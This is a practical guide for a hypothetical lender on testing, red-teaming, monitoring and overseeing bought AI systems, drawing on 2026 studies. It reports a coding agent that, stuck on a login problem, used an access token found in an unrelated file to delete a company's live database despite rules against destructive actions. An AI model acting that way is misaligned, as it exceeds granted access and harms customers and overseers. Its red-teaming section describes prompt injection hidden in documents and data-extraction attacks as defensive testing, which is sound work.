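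The exchange of information can also fail when agents use outside services. Schnurr points out that an agent may call a search engine or another such service mid-task, and that the service's owner may not know that a high-risk system is using it. The system's provider and the service's owner can hardly sign a written agreement beforehand. The open-source exemption in Article 25(4) doesn't solve this, because free web services are rarely open source. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that agents widen the existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers, and that disclosure duties won't be enough to deal with responsibility spread over so many firms.

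Suppose the lender lets its assistant move payment dates and look up exchange rates online. It can't sign a contract with every website the assistant might visit, but it can restrict the assistant to one rate provider under contract. It can also let the assistant move payment dates by up to seven days and have an employee approve anything longer. The lender would be responsible for the assistant's mistakes, but these limits would keep the harm manageable even if its supplier never explained why the mistakes happened.

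## Assessing and testing a bought system before launch

A lender that limits what its assistant may do still has to find out how often the assistant makes mistakes within those limits, and should do so before customers use it. The law or a code may require the lender to assess some of its systems. The work follows much the same order whether or not an assessment is required, and most of it needs no access to the model's internals.

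| Step | Access it needs | The assistant, which the lender configured | The scoring tool, which a vendor built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the use | Knowledge of the business | Yes | Yes, with the vendor's instructions |
| List the harms | Knowledge of customers and procedures | Yes | Yes |
| Test on the firm's own cases | The finished system and a record of the right answers | Yes | If the vendor agrees to score past borrowers |
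| Attack it | Permission, and a copy with invented accounts | If the model's host permits it | If the vendor permits it |
| Compare groups | Outputs, outcomes and data on who belongs to which group | Partly: it knows each customer's language but not their ethnicity | Partly: it can't know whether people it refused would have repaid |
| Set controls | Control of the software around the model | Yes | Only over the cut-off and what staff do with the score |
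| Decide | The freedom to say no | Yes | Yes, until it signs the contract |

### Writing down the use

The lender starts with a page that describes what the assistant is for. The assistant explains existing loans, payment dates and fees to customers in English, French and Portuguese. It doesn't estimate eligibility, negotiate or advise people on their debts, and it passes those conversations to staff. The page is precise enough if two employees who read the same conversation agree on whether the assistant should have answered.

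It should also record how well the present arrangement works. If call-centre staff give a wrong repayment date in one call in 200, an assistant that does so in one conversation in 1,000 is an improvement. Many firms have never measured their staff's error rate, so they have nothing to compare the test results with.

### Listing who could be harmed

Identifying and sorting risks is the core of an impact assessment. In its guide for managers, ISED suggests considering intended uses, unintended but foreseeable uses, and deliberate misuse, then sorting the risks by likelihood, severity and whom they affect. It recommends workshops with staff from several departments and written scenarios for different groups of users. Customer-service staff will probably contribute most, because they know what customers misunderstand. Last year's complaints are also a good source of risks to consider.

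| Who | What could happen | Likelihood | Severity | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer behind on payments | The assistant says that skipping a payment is free | Medium | High | Questions about missed payments, including vague ones |
| A customer writing in a second language | The assistant misreads the question and quotes another loan's terms | High | Medium | The same questions in imperfect French and Portuguese |
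| Any customer | A stranger gets the assistant to reveal account details | Low | Very high | Attempts on invented accounts |
| An applicant with a short credit history | The scoring tool refuses a reliable borrower | High | High | A comparison of refusals across groups |

Each row ends in a test, so the assessment does more than describe risks. A data scientist interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) works in a similar way. He lists the outcomes his team wants to avoid, turns them into requirements, and ties every test to a requirement. When a test fails, the team knows which requirement the product doesn't meet.

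Firms often rank risks by multiplying likelihood by severity, which can put a frequent nuisance above the rare disclosure of someone's bank details. The lender would do better to leave very severe harms out of the ranking and prevent them by design, since testing can't show that they will never happen.

### What a supplier's scores predict

Model developers publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Research from 2026 gives little support for relying on these scores in place of a buyer's own testing.

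A competition to build AI agents for industrial maintenance gave one test of whether public scores predict performance on hidden tests. Teams competed on a public leaderboard before the organisers ran their entries on the hidden tests. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that the 20 teams in the planning track scored 11 points lower on average in the hidden tests. One public leader fell from 73% to 45%, while two teams rose from 45% to 64%. The two rankings still had a correlation of 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the execution track, the correlation among 13 teams was −0.13, so the public scores did not predict the hidden ones.

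Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, treat the execution result as only suggestive because, with thirteen teams, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45. They argue that leaderboards should rank systems by predictive validity, meaning how well a system's rank in one set of tests predicts its rank in new ones. They haven't yet tested their proposed score.

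The best model also depends on the task. *CoEval* (2026) ranked six models on clinical, legal, coding and mathematical tasks. Three different models came first in at least one field. The overall leader came first only in law but was second or third in the other fields, so a buyer who followed the overall ranking would have done reasonably well.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 open-weight models on common-sense benchmarks and on eight tasks that should need the same skill, such as understanding an indirect request. After they allowed for each model's size and general ability, the benchmarks consistently predicted results on only a few of the tasks, and cleaned-up versions predicted no better. For models that learn from tables of data, the kind used in credit scoring, *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks* (2026)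 similarly reports that rankings on public datasets did not carry over to company data.

Small differences at the top of a leaderboard may also be luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that, after accounting for chance, several models shared the top tier on 12 of 14 benchmarks.

Benchmarks are still an easy way to draw up a shortlist. Some practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed use public leaderboards for this, although one called standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for the product itself.

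### Testing on the lender's own cases

The lender takes real questions from emails and calls, removes the personal details, and writes down the right answer to each before it sees the assistant's. It then tests the exact product that customers will use, with the same model version, instructions, documents and tools.

Suppose a lender asks the assistant 300 questions and gets no wrong answers. If the assistant fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of 300 right answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5% when *p* is 1% and smaller for any higher *p*. The lender can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For any number of tests *n* without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

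| Tests without a failure | Ceiling on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in 40,000 conversations a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 4,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4 |

The true rate may be far below the ceiling, but a small test can easily miss a serious fault. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 conversations has a 74% chance of passing 300 tests without a mistake. If one of the 300 answers is wrong, the ceiling rises to about 1.6%. Correcting that fault and rerunning the same questions shows mainly that the assistant can now answer those questions, so the lender needs new ones for the retest.

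The 3/*n* rule holds only if the tests are independent, the failure rate is stable, and whoever marks the answers notices every failure. Thirty questions, each reworded ten ways, make 300 prompts but may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate near 10% rather than 1%.

The mix of test questions also matters. If 15% of conversations concern repayment terms, 300 tests in the same proportions include only 45 on that topic. With no failures, the ceiling on the failure rate for repayment questions is 3/45, or 6.7%. The assistant has 6,000 such conversations a month, so all 400 failures consistent with the test results could be on the topic where they do the most damage. Running 300 tests on repayment terms alone, again with no failures, would reduce that number to 60.

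### When test questions differ from real ones

Adding more tests doesn't help if the test questions are unlike those real customers ask. Staff tend to write complete, correctly spelled questions, while a worried customer may write "why u charge me twice".

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much worse chatbots can perform with users than when tested alone. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use any other method. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group.

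In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the person's opening message left out information the model needed, which was part of the reason for the failures. Neither exam-style benchmark questions nor simulated patients played by another AI predicted these failures. The models, which included GPT-4o, are old by now, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but people will probably go on leaving them out.

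The lender can copy the method on a small scale. It could ask 50 people who resemble its customers to use the assistant to find out what paying two weeks late would cost, then ask them what they think the answer is. This would reveal correct replies that customers misread, which the lender would miss if it only checked the assistant's answers to a list of prompts.

### What testing looks like in practice

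Few firms run close to 30,000 tests. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a Singaporean government agency, matched 17 organisations that had generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Most of the testers used a few hundred cases, according to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), so even a test with no failures could not have ruled out a failure rate of around 1%. Two used tens of thousands or more. Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and 13 of the 17 had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. The foundation chose not to see the results, so the pilot shows how firms test but not how well their applications worked.

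Even specialists can get this arithmetic wrong. In a guest article in the same report, the co-founder of a testing company wrote that about 10,000 prompts would be enough to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. The correct figure is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is 63%.

Marking the answers takes the most work. If an employee needs two minutes for each, 30,000 answers take 1,000 hours. Most testers in the Singapore pilot therefore used another AI model as a judge, usually with people checking some of its verdicts. Patel and colleagues cite a benchmark on which an AI judge's reliability score was 0.61, while human experts scored between 0.74 and 0.82. The lender could reasonably let an AI judge mark 3,000 answers if its staff re-mark a few hundred, including some that the judge passed. Staff should also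 mark every answer on repayment terms by hand.

Smaller product teams often test less formally. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, most of whom build products on models that other companies trained. Twelve began with "vibe checks", in which they tried the product and judged whether it felt right. This is a sensible way to start, because it shows a team what to look for. The researchers also identified a "results-actionability gap", in which teams collected evidence of failures but couldn't tell whether the instructions, the document search or the model had caused them.

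The lender can partly close this gap in its assistant, because it built the parts around the model. For every test, it saves the documents the search found. If the current fee table isn't among them, the search failed. If the table is there but the answer is wrong, the lender pastes the table into the question and tries again with simpler instructions. If the error persists, the model is the likely cause, and the lender needs the supplier's help or a way to avoid the question. It can't do any of this with the scoring tool, which returns only a score.

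### Attacking it as a malicious user would

Testers also have to try to make the assistant fail. They ask it to reveal another customer's balance, promise a lower interest rate, or repeat its own instructions. They hide commands in a document that the assistant will read, much as the researchers who found the Copilot flaw did with an email. They should do all this on a copy of the system with invented accounts, because a successful attack on the real one would be a data breach.

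Attacks by insiders are also worth testing. In the Singapore pilot, one testing firm tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot disclose confidential designs and other intellectual property. Another firm, testing a customer-service chatbot in Malaysia, wrote attacks based on the country's religious and racial sensitivities, which a general list of attacks would probably have missed.

The 3/*n* rule is no use here because attackers don't choose questions at random. A sentence that unlocks account details may work every time, and other people may copy it. The lender should record how many different kinds of attack succeed and how long each took to find. If none succeed, it should treat that as weak evidence that the system is secure.

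The same session should also include milder changes. Patel and colleagues suggest rewording a request, renaming the things it mentions, shifting its dates or adding irrelevant details. An assistant that can explain a fee charged in March should also be able to explain the same fee charged in April.

### Comparing error rates across groups

A tool can be accurate on average and still fail one group of people far more often than another. Suppose the vendor agrees to score 1,000 of the lender's past borrowers, and the lender already knows who repaid.

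| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers | 800 | 200 |
| The tool would approve | 712 (89%) | 150 (75%) |
| Borrowers who repaid | 720 | 160 |
| Of those who repaid, the tool would refuse | 36 (5%) | 24 (15%) |

The gap in approvals is 14 points, but that alone doesn't show unfairness, since a smaller share of group B repaid. If the tool had treated reliable and unreliable borrowers in group B as it treated those in group A, it would have approved 83% of group B. Differences in repayment therefore explain six points of the gap, and the tool's extra mistakes explain the other eight. A reliable borrower in group B is three times as likely to be refused as one in group A. Yet the vendor could truthfully report that the tool refuses only 6.8% of reliable borrowers overall.

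With 160 reliable borrowers in group B, the true refusal rate behind the measured 15% could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 21%, which is still well above 5%. If the tool had refused three out of only 20, the range would be about 3% to 38%, and the lender would have learned very little. The lender would also need about 2,300 tests in each language to detect reliably that the assistant is wrong in 2% of French conversations and 1% of English ones.

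Past loans also leave out everyone the lender used to refuse. If staff used to turn away good applicants from group B, the comparison can't show it. The lender may not hold data on ethnicity, although EU law will let it process such data for bias checks under strict conditions.

A buyer can still learn a lot from outputs alone. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes an audit of a commercial model that identifies patients who may be near the end of life. The auditors compared its flags with clinicians' expectations. In one hospital setting, it flagged only 20% of the patients whose death would not have surprised the clinicians, while a model the hospital had developed itself flagged 69%. Neither model did worse for one sex, but both missed more Hispanic or Latino men whose race was recorded as "Other".

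### Why the lender can't simply correct the scores

A deployer that finds such a gap may be tempted to adjust the outputs until the groups look equal. Colleges, for example, buy systems that predict which students will not finish, so that advisers can help them. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 student records from an Ontario college to test six published methods of making such predictions fairer. They used only what a college could access without opening the vendor's model.

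The methods mostly moved errors from one group to another. Two of them favoured international students, whom the system already predicted to succeed more often than domestic students. This happened because the researchers' versions of these methods treated a group's small size as a sign of disadvantage. Another method brought the groups' rates close together but flagged about half of all students for help, when advisers could handle between 8% and 25%. McConvey and colleagues call the general pattern "fairness theatre", in which the figures on the dashboard converge while the errors that affect people stay the same or get worse.

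The study covered one college and simulated the limits a buyer faces, so its exact results may not transfer to lending, but part of the difficulty is mathematical and does transfer. If groups repay at different rates, an imperfect score can't give them equal approval rates and equal error rates while also indicating the same chance of repayment in every group. The lender has to decide which kind of equality matters most. For credit, the best choice seems to be equal approval rates across groups for people who would have repaid, because they have done nothing to deserve a refusal.

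The lender could then have an employee review every refusal near the cut-off, or lower the cut-off for all applicants and accept some more bad loans. Setting a separate cut-off for each group could itself be illegal discrimination. If the gap between groups remains, the lender can only press the vendor for a better model or buy another tool.

### Setting controls

Testing shows the lender where it needs controls. The most dependable controls don't rely on the model's judgement. For example, if the lender's ordinary software lets the assistant open only the logged-in customer's account, no prompt can make it read another one. Instructing the model to keep accounts private is a much weaker control.

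A filter falls between the two, and the lender has to test it as well. Suppose 2,000 customers a month ask how much more they could borrow, and a filter sends 95% of them to staff. The other 100 still reach the model. If the filter also wrongly blocks 2% of the remaining 38,000 conversations, 760 customers a month get no answer to an ordinary question. Changi Airport, a deployer in the Singapore pilot, had its testers measure such false refusals in its chatbot.

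Narrowing a bought system's scope is often cheaper than having the supplier repair the model. If tests show that a lender's assistant can't explain compound interest, the lender can remove that topic from its scope. Few suppliers could repair the model within a month for one mid-sized customer.

The lender can't repair the model or inspect its training data. It is also badly placed to test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The developer has to do this testing, because it takes specialists and preferably a version of the model without its safeguards. When the hosted version refuses a request, the lender can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards blocked the answer. The lender can limit what a capable model is able to do by giving the assistant few tools.

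### Deciding whether to launch

The lender should write down its launch conditions before it sees any test results. For example, it might require no wrong answers in 300 tests on repayment terms, no disclosure of another customer's data, and an error rate of at most 2% in each language. If the assistant fails only in Portuguese, the lender can launch in the other two languages. It can also begin with a few hundred real conversations in which an employee reads each reply before the customer does, because real conversations are better evidence than invented questions.

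Buyers' most common mistake is trusting the supplier's claims without checking them. Ontario's procurement agency approved 20 vendors of "AI scribes", which write up doctors' conversations with patients. According to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*, the accuracy of the notes counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for up to 30%. The province's auditor general reviewed tests of two simulated consultations for each vendor. All 20 vendors' products made errors or left something out, and nine invented information (*Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*). Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* (2026), written by doctors, argues that the worst finding was the agency's reliance on vendors' unchecked statements.

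Critics replied that the products have improved since those tests and that nobody has reported harm to a patient (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). This is a fair defence of today's products, but it doesn't justify a scoring system that would have approved the worst of those tested.

Suppliers' own reports seldom give buyers enough evidence of how well a system performs. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 standard questionnaires that AI vendors had completed for US local governments. Twenty-one contained no performance results. One vendor claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing" without describing the test. Interviews in the study suggest this is because many vendors saw the questionnaires as a chance to advertise, while governments wanted evidence. The researchers recommend treating the answers as the start of a conversation,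 which seems right for a buyer with time to ask follow-up questions.

Many US hospitals have used predictive models without testing them on local data. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025, and that 88% of those had tools from outside developers other than their records supplier. Earlier survey figures in *Moving beyond the benchmarks* show that only 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked for bias. Better-funded hospitals ran these checks more often. The hospitals reported this themselves, so the true shares may be lower. The same paper describes a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When outsiders tested it, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1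 is perfect, far below what its seller had advertised.

A firm can also go wrong by testing properly once and then stopping, because the result applies only to the model version, documents and kind of customer it tested. The lender can make retesting easier by keeping 300 marked questions to rerun after every change, along with some new ones. A new location also counts as a change, as the vending-machine agent's losses at the newspaper showed.

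The last mistake is to write the impact assessment after the decision. Canadian Healthcare Technology reports that five of the approved scribe vendors had not submitted the risk or privacy assessments that the agency required. In the Singapore pilot, 16 of the 17 applications were already in use when the outside testers arrived, though seven of those had only a limited group of users. Late testing can still find faults, but by then the firm has paid for the system, managers have announced it, and staff have learned to use it.

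An assessment of this kind is easy to recognise because it is dated after the contract, rates every risk as acceptable, and led to no changes in the system. The lender can protect itself by drafting its table of harms before it meets any vendor, and by making part of the payment depend on the product passing the lender's own tests.

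## Supervising a deployed system and acting on failures

A test before launch covers only one version of a system and the questions its testers thought of. Once customers are using the system, someone has to find the failures that the tests missed. Canada's code, the EU AI Act and NIST's framework all assign this task to the deployer, and they assign it few others as clearly. The reason is practical, since a model's developer would never notice that the hypothetical lender's assistant was quoting last year's late fees.

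Deployers get much less help with how to monitor. In 2025, NIST held three workshops on monitoring, which drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) reports that participants found no trusted standards for monitoring methods or tools. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The lender therefore has to design its own monitoring.

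### What to record

For each conversation, the lender stores the customer's words, the reply, the time, the model version, the instructions in force, the documents the search returned and anything a connected tool did. Without the version and the documents, an employee who finds a wrong answer can't tell whether a new model or an old fee table caused it. The lender also records what happened next, because a customer who phones an hour after receiving a correct reply may have found it hard to understand.

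These logs create a privacy risk because customers who miss payments often explain why, and the reasons include illness and divorce. Rao and colleagues list privacy among the barriers to monitoring and note that a firm may not be able to legally share personal data in its logs without consent. But ISED suggests that managers share monitoring data with developers. The lender can usually protect customers' privacy and still inform the developer by reproducing the fault with an invented customer and sending that conversation instead.

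An organization's logs don't capture all of its staff's AI use. Participants in the NIST workshops worried about staff who use AI services through personal accounts. If a credit officer pastes an applicant's file into a chatbot on a personal account, the lender has no record of it. The best remedy is probably an approved tool good enough that staff will use it.

### How much a random sample reveals

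If one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong and staff read 500 a month, chosen at random, they have a 39% chance of seeing at least one failure in a month (1 − 0.999^500). For a 95% chance, they would need to read about 3,000, by the 3/*n* rule from the tests before launch.

| Conversations read | Chance of seeing at least one failure | Staff time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 3 hours |
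| 500 | 39% | 17 hours |
| 1,000 | 63% | 33 hours |
| 3,000 | 95% | 100 hours |

Staff who read 500 conversations a month take six months to read 3,000, and by then about 240 customers have received a wrong answer. Reading random conversations is also a poor way to detect a rising failure rate. If the rate doubled, the average number of failures in the monthly sample would rise from a half to one, a change too small for anyone to notice.

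Choosing which conversations to read helps more than reading a few more. If all 40 failures were among the 6,000 monthly conversations on repayment terms, reading 500 conversations from that topic alone would give a 97% chance of finding one. Since the lender doesn't know where the failures are, it might read 400 conversations about repayment and 100 about everything else. The chance of finding a failure would then be above 90% if they were all about repayment, but about 11% if they were all elsewhere.

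### Complaints, flags and automated checks

Customers find some failures. Even if only one in 20 of those who receive a wrong answer complains, 40 failures a month give the lender an 87% chance of at least one complaint, which is higher than the chance of finding a failure through 500 random readings. But customers rarely complain about a mistake in their favour, and people writing in a second language may not complain at all. Complaints are less useful for the scoring tool because refused applicants cannot tell that the score was wrong. ISED suggests several feedback channels, open to people affected by a system as well as its users, and this seems worth the cost for a lender.

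Software can also flag conversations with warning signs, such as a customer who asks the same question three times or a reply containing a sum that isn't in the fee table. Suppose such rules flag 800 conversations a month, including 24 of the 40 that contain failures. Staff who read all 800 find about one failure per 33 conversations, compared with one per 1,000 in a random sample. The other 16 failures are among the 39,200 unflagged conversations. Staff who read only flagged conversations will never learn what the rules miss, and reading 500 of the unflagged ones at random would give them only an 18% chance of finding any of the 16.

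A second AI model can check every conversation. If it catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good conversations, it produces 32 correct alerts and about 800 false ones, so only one alert in 26 is real. Halving the false alarms would save staff about 13 hours a month and probably keep them reading alerts carefully for longer.

Automated checkers miss errors they share with the system they check. If the lender's fee table is out of date, the assistant quotes the wrong fee and a checker using the same table approves it. A checker built on the same model may misread a question in the same way. Checkers that read only the transcript also miss failures outside the conversation, such as when the assistant tells a customer that it has moved a payment date but the date hasn't changed. An ordinary program that compares conversations with the account records each night would catch this.

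| Method | What it finds best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random reading | Common failures, including kinds nobody expected | Most rare failures |
| Reading by topic | Failures where the lender expects harm | Failures in topics it thought safe |
| Complaints | Failures that cost customers money they notice | Mistakes in the customer's favour, and wrong scores |
| Flagged conversations | Failures that leave a visible sign | Wrong answers that customers calmly accept |
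| AI checker | Replies that contradict the documents | Errors in the documents, and mistakes the checker shares |
| Comparison with account records | Promised actions that never happened | Anything that needs judgement |

A few random readings are still worth keeping alongside the other methods, because they are the only check on all the others.

### Whether reviewers notice the errors they read

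The calculations so far assume that employees recognise a wrong answer when they read it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested this with 36 people who each supervised an AI coding agent through six Python tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that failed a visible check in two, and code that passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions.

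The programmers fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. Those who succeeded spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who failed, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

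A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are tiny, but if the pattern holds, a reviewer's caution can wear off after a single correct result, which is worrying because most results are correct.

If the lender's staff noticed only 39% of the failures they read, their chance of finding one in 500 random conversations would fall from 39% to 18%, and they would need to read about 7,600 conversations for a 95% chance. The 39% detection rate is probably too low for late fees, since comparing a fee with a table is easier than finding a bug, but it may be about right for a long conversation about debt.

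Doctors do better on average, except when a source seems to support an AI system's wrong answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if its sources didn't seem to support it, but in only 8 of 23 if a source did. The researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap.

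This applies to the lender, whose assistant could easily link to a real policy page but summarize it wrongly. A reviewer who sees the link but doesn't open it hasn't checked the summary.

A person who agrees with an AI's wrong answer may have made the same mistake without it. In a trial with pathologists in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the final diagnosis matched it in 93 of them. But the pathologists had already been wrong without the AI in 81 of the 93, so they switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in 12. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found that experts gave up a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments and corrected a wrong one in 29. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made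 the resulting errors larger.

Laboratory studies may exaggerate deference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found deference and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answer, while all four that found no deference tested experts on work like their own. The medical results fit this pattern fairly well, since experts seldom abandoned a correct view. Credit officers are experts too, but the lender would be unwise to rely on expertise to prevent deference when an officer is handling the 80th file of the day.

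### Staffing and authority

Oversight works best when the reviewer can form an independent view and check the AI's answer easily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that people over-rely on AI less often if they decide before seeing its recommendation, and that explanations help when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. Deciding first isn't complete protection, because Chanda's physicians did so and still over-relied on the AI. It also takes time, so the lender might require it only for refusals and borderline scores.

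Better displays are a limited remedy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that an agent shows its user and tested it with 12 people. The new display helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display that the agent was right.

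The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra work. If the lender's officers can accept a score with one click but need a form and a manager's signature to overrule it, they will mostly accept it. Officers should be able to overrule a score on their own and give the reason in a sentence.

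The lender can use its own records to check whether the reviews are real. Suppose it refuses 200 applicants a month. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing them takes about 67 hours, a little under half of one person's month. If the logs show that one officer reviewed all 200 in ten hours, the officer spent three minutes on each file, too little time to read it. Another warning sign is a year in which nobody overruled the tool.

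A more direct test is for the lender to slip 20 invented applications with known mistakes into the queue each month and count how many the officers catch. It should tell them the result. In Dissanayake's experiment, the share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw their first-round results, though practice may account for some of the rise.

EU law doesn't require a firm to go this far. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design measures for human oversight but doesn't clearly require deployers to implement all of them. Deployers can largely decide for themselves how well their appointed overseers must do the job.

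### When the supplier changes the model

When a new version arrives, the lender reruns the 300 marked questions it kept from its tests before launch. It should compare the two versions question by question, because a version with a better total can still make new mistakes. Suppose the old version answered 291 correctly and the new one 292. The new version may have fixed seven old mistakes and made six new ones. If four of the six concern missed payments, the lender should stay on the old version while its contract allows.

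The same model can also give different answers to the same question. The lender should therefore run the old version twice first, to see how many answers change between runs. If nine answers differ between versions and eight of them got worse, chance alone would make eight or more worse only about 2% of the time.

Suppliers don't always announce changes, but asking the assistant the same 50 questions every night would reveal most of the changes that matter. The assistant has about 200 conversations a day on repayment terms, so a fault in those answers could reach 1,400 customers before a weekly check found it, and 200 before a nightly one. The lender can also submit the same 200 invented applicants to the scoring tool each month. Such tools normally return the same score for the same data, so any difference means the vendor has changed something.

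Features that vendors add to existing products need the same care. Workshop participants told NIST that they struggled to check such features before they went live. For example, the lender would acquire an AI system without buying one if the vendor of its phone system switched on call summaries overnight.

An unchanged tool can also perform worse when conditions change. If interest rates rise sharply, applicants who were safe last year may not be safe now. Bad loans can take a year or more to show up, so the lender has to watch for earlier signs, such as a shift in applicants' incomes or a falling approval rate in one group.

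### Switching it off

The lender already has one switch for repayment questions and another for the whole assistant, but it still has to decide who may use them at night. If employees need a director's permission, they will wait until the office opens while the assistant goes on answering. The lender should let the night team switch the assistant off when they suspect a failure, and promise not to blame anyone for a false alarm.

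Stopping the assistant doesn't help the customers it has already misled. The lender can use the version numbers recorded in its logs to find the conversations that may be affected. If the fault began with a new model version nine days ago, the logs contain about 1,800 conversations on repayment terms since then. An AI checker can narrow these down to the ones that mention the faulty rule. Staff then read those, and the lender writes to everyone who received a wrong answer.

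Before switching the assistant back on, the lender should know what caused the failure and retest the assistant on that topic with new questions. If the lender retires the assistant, it has to cancel the access keys, get its data back or have the supplier delete it, and keep any logs that the law or a pending complaint requires.

### Reporting an incident

The lender won't need to report most of its failures to a regulator, but it should record them internally and tell the supplier if the model is at fault.

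| What happened | Who hears first | Who hears next |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant quoted an old late fee to one customer | The employee who maintains the fee table | The customer, with a correction |
| A new model version misread the fee table for 60 customers | The model's host | All 60 customers |
| The assistant showed a customer someone else's balance | Whoever can switch it off | Privacy regulators and the person whose data it was |
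| From December 2027, the scoring tool discriminated unlawfully against one nationality | The tool's vendor | The market surveillance authority |

The last case is a serious incident under the EU AI Act. A reporting form accompanies the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes the form as having five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system. The form is for providers, but a deployer that kept good logs can answer much of it.

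One event can also trigger several reports. Latham & Watkins notes that the draft guidance covers overlaps with reporting duties under other EU laws. A leaked balance, for example, may fall under data protection law, which generally gives a firm 72 hours to notify the authority. In Canada, ISED points to existing schemes for medical devices, consumer products and transport, and to new rules on cyber incidents for designated operators in sectors such as banking.

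A deployer that reports a serious incident may get little information back. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the Act requires the provider to investigate the incident but does not specifically require it to report the findings. The lender should ask for the findings in its contract.

Public databases of AI incidents contain little that deployers reported directly. ISED describes the two best known. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news articles, while the AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, which an editor approves. Both depend on events that somebody has made public. A participant in the NIST workshops complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". If a deployer reports a fault only to its supplier, neither database will record it, so the number of entries can't show how often AI failures happen.

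### An agent that deleted a database

AI agents are harder to supervise because they act before anyone reads what they wrote. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane) is the founder's account of a failure on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. A coding agent sold by Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when it hit a login problem. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting firm. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

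PocketOS had given the agent written rules against destructive actions, but Railway's interface did not require confirmation. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so it looked like any other request from a script. Railway later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Railway then made every deletion through this route reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its website already were.

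| Fact | Could PocketOS have known it beforehand? |
|---|---|
| The agent could read a file with a token in it | Yes, by listing every credential the agent could reach |
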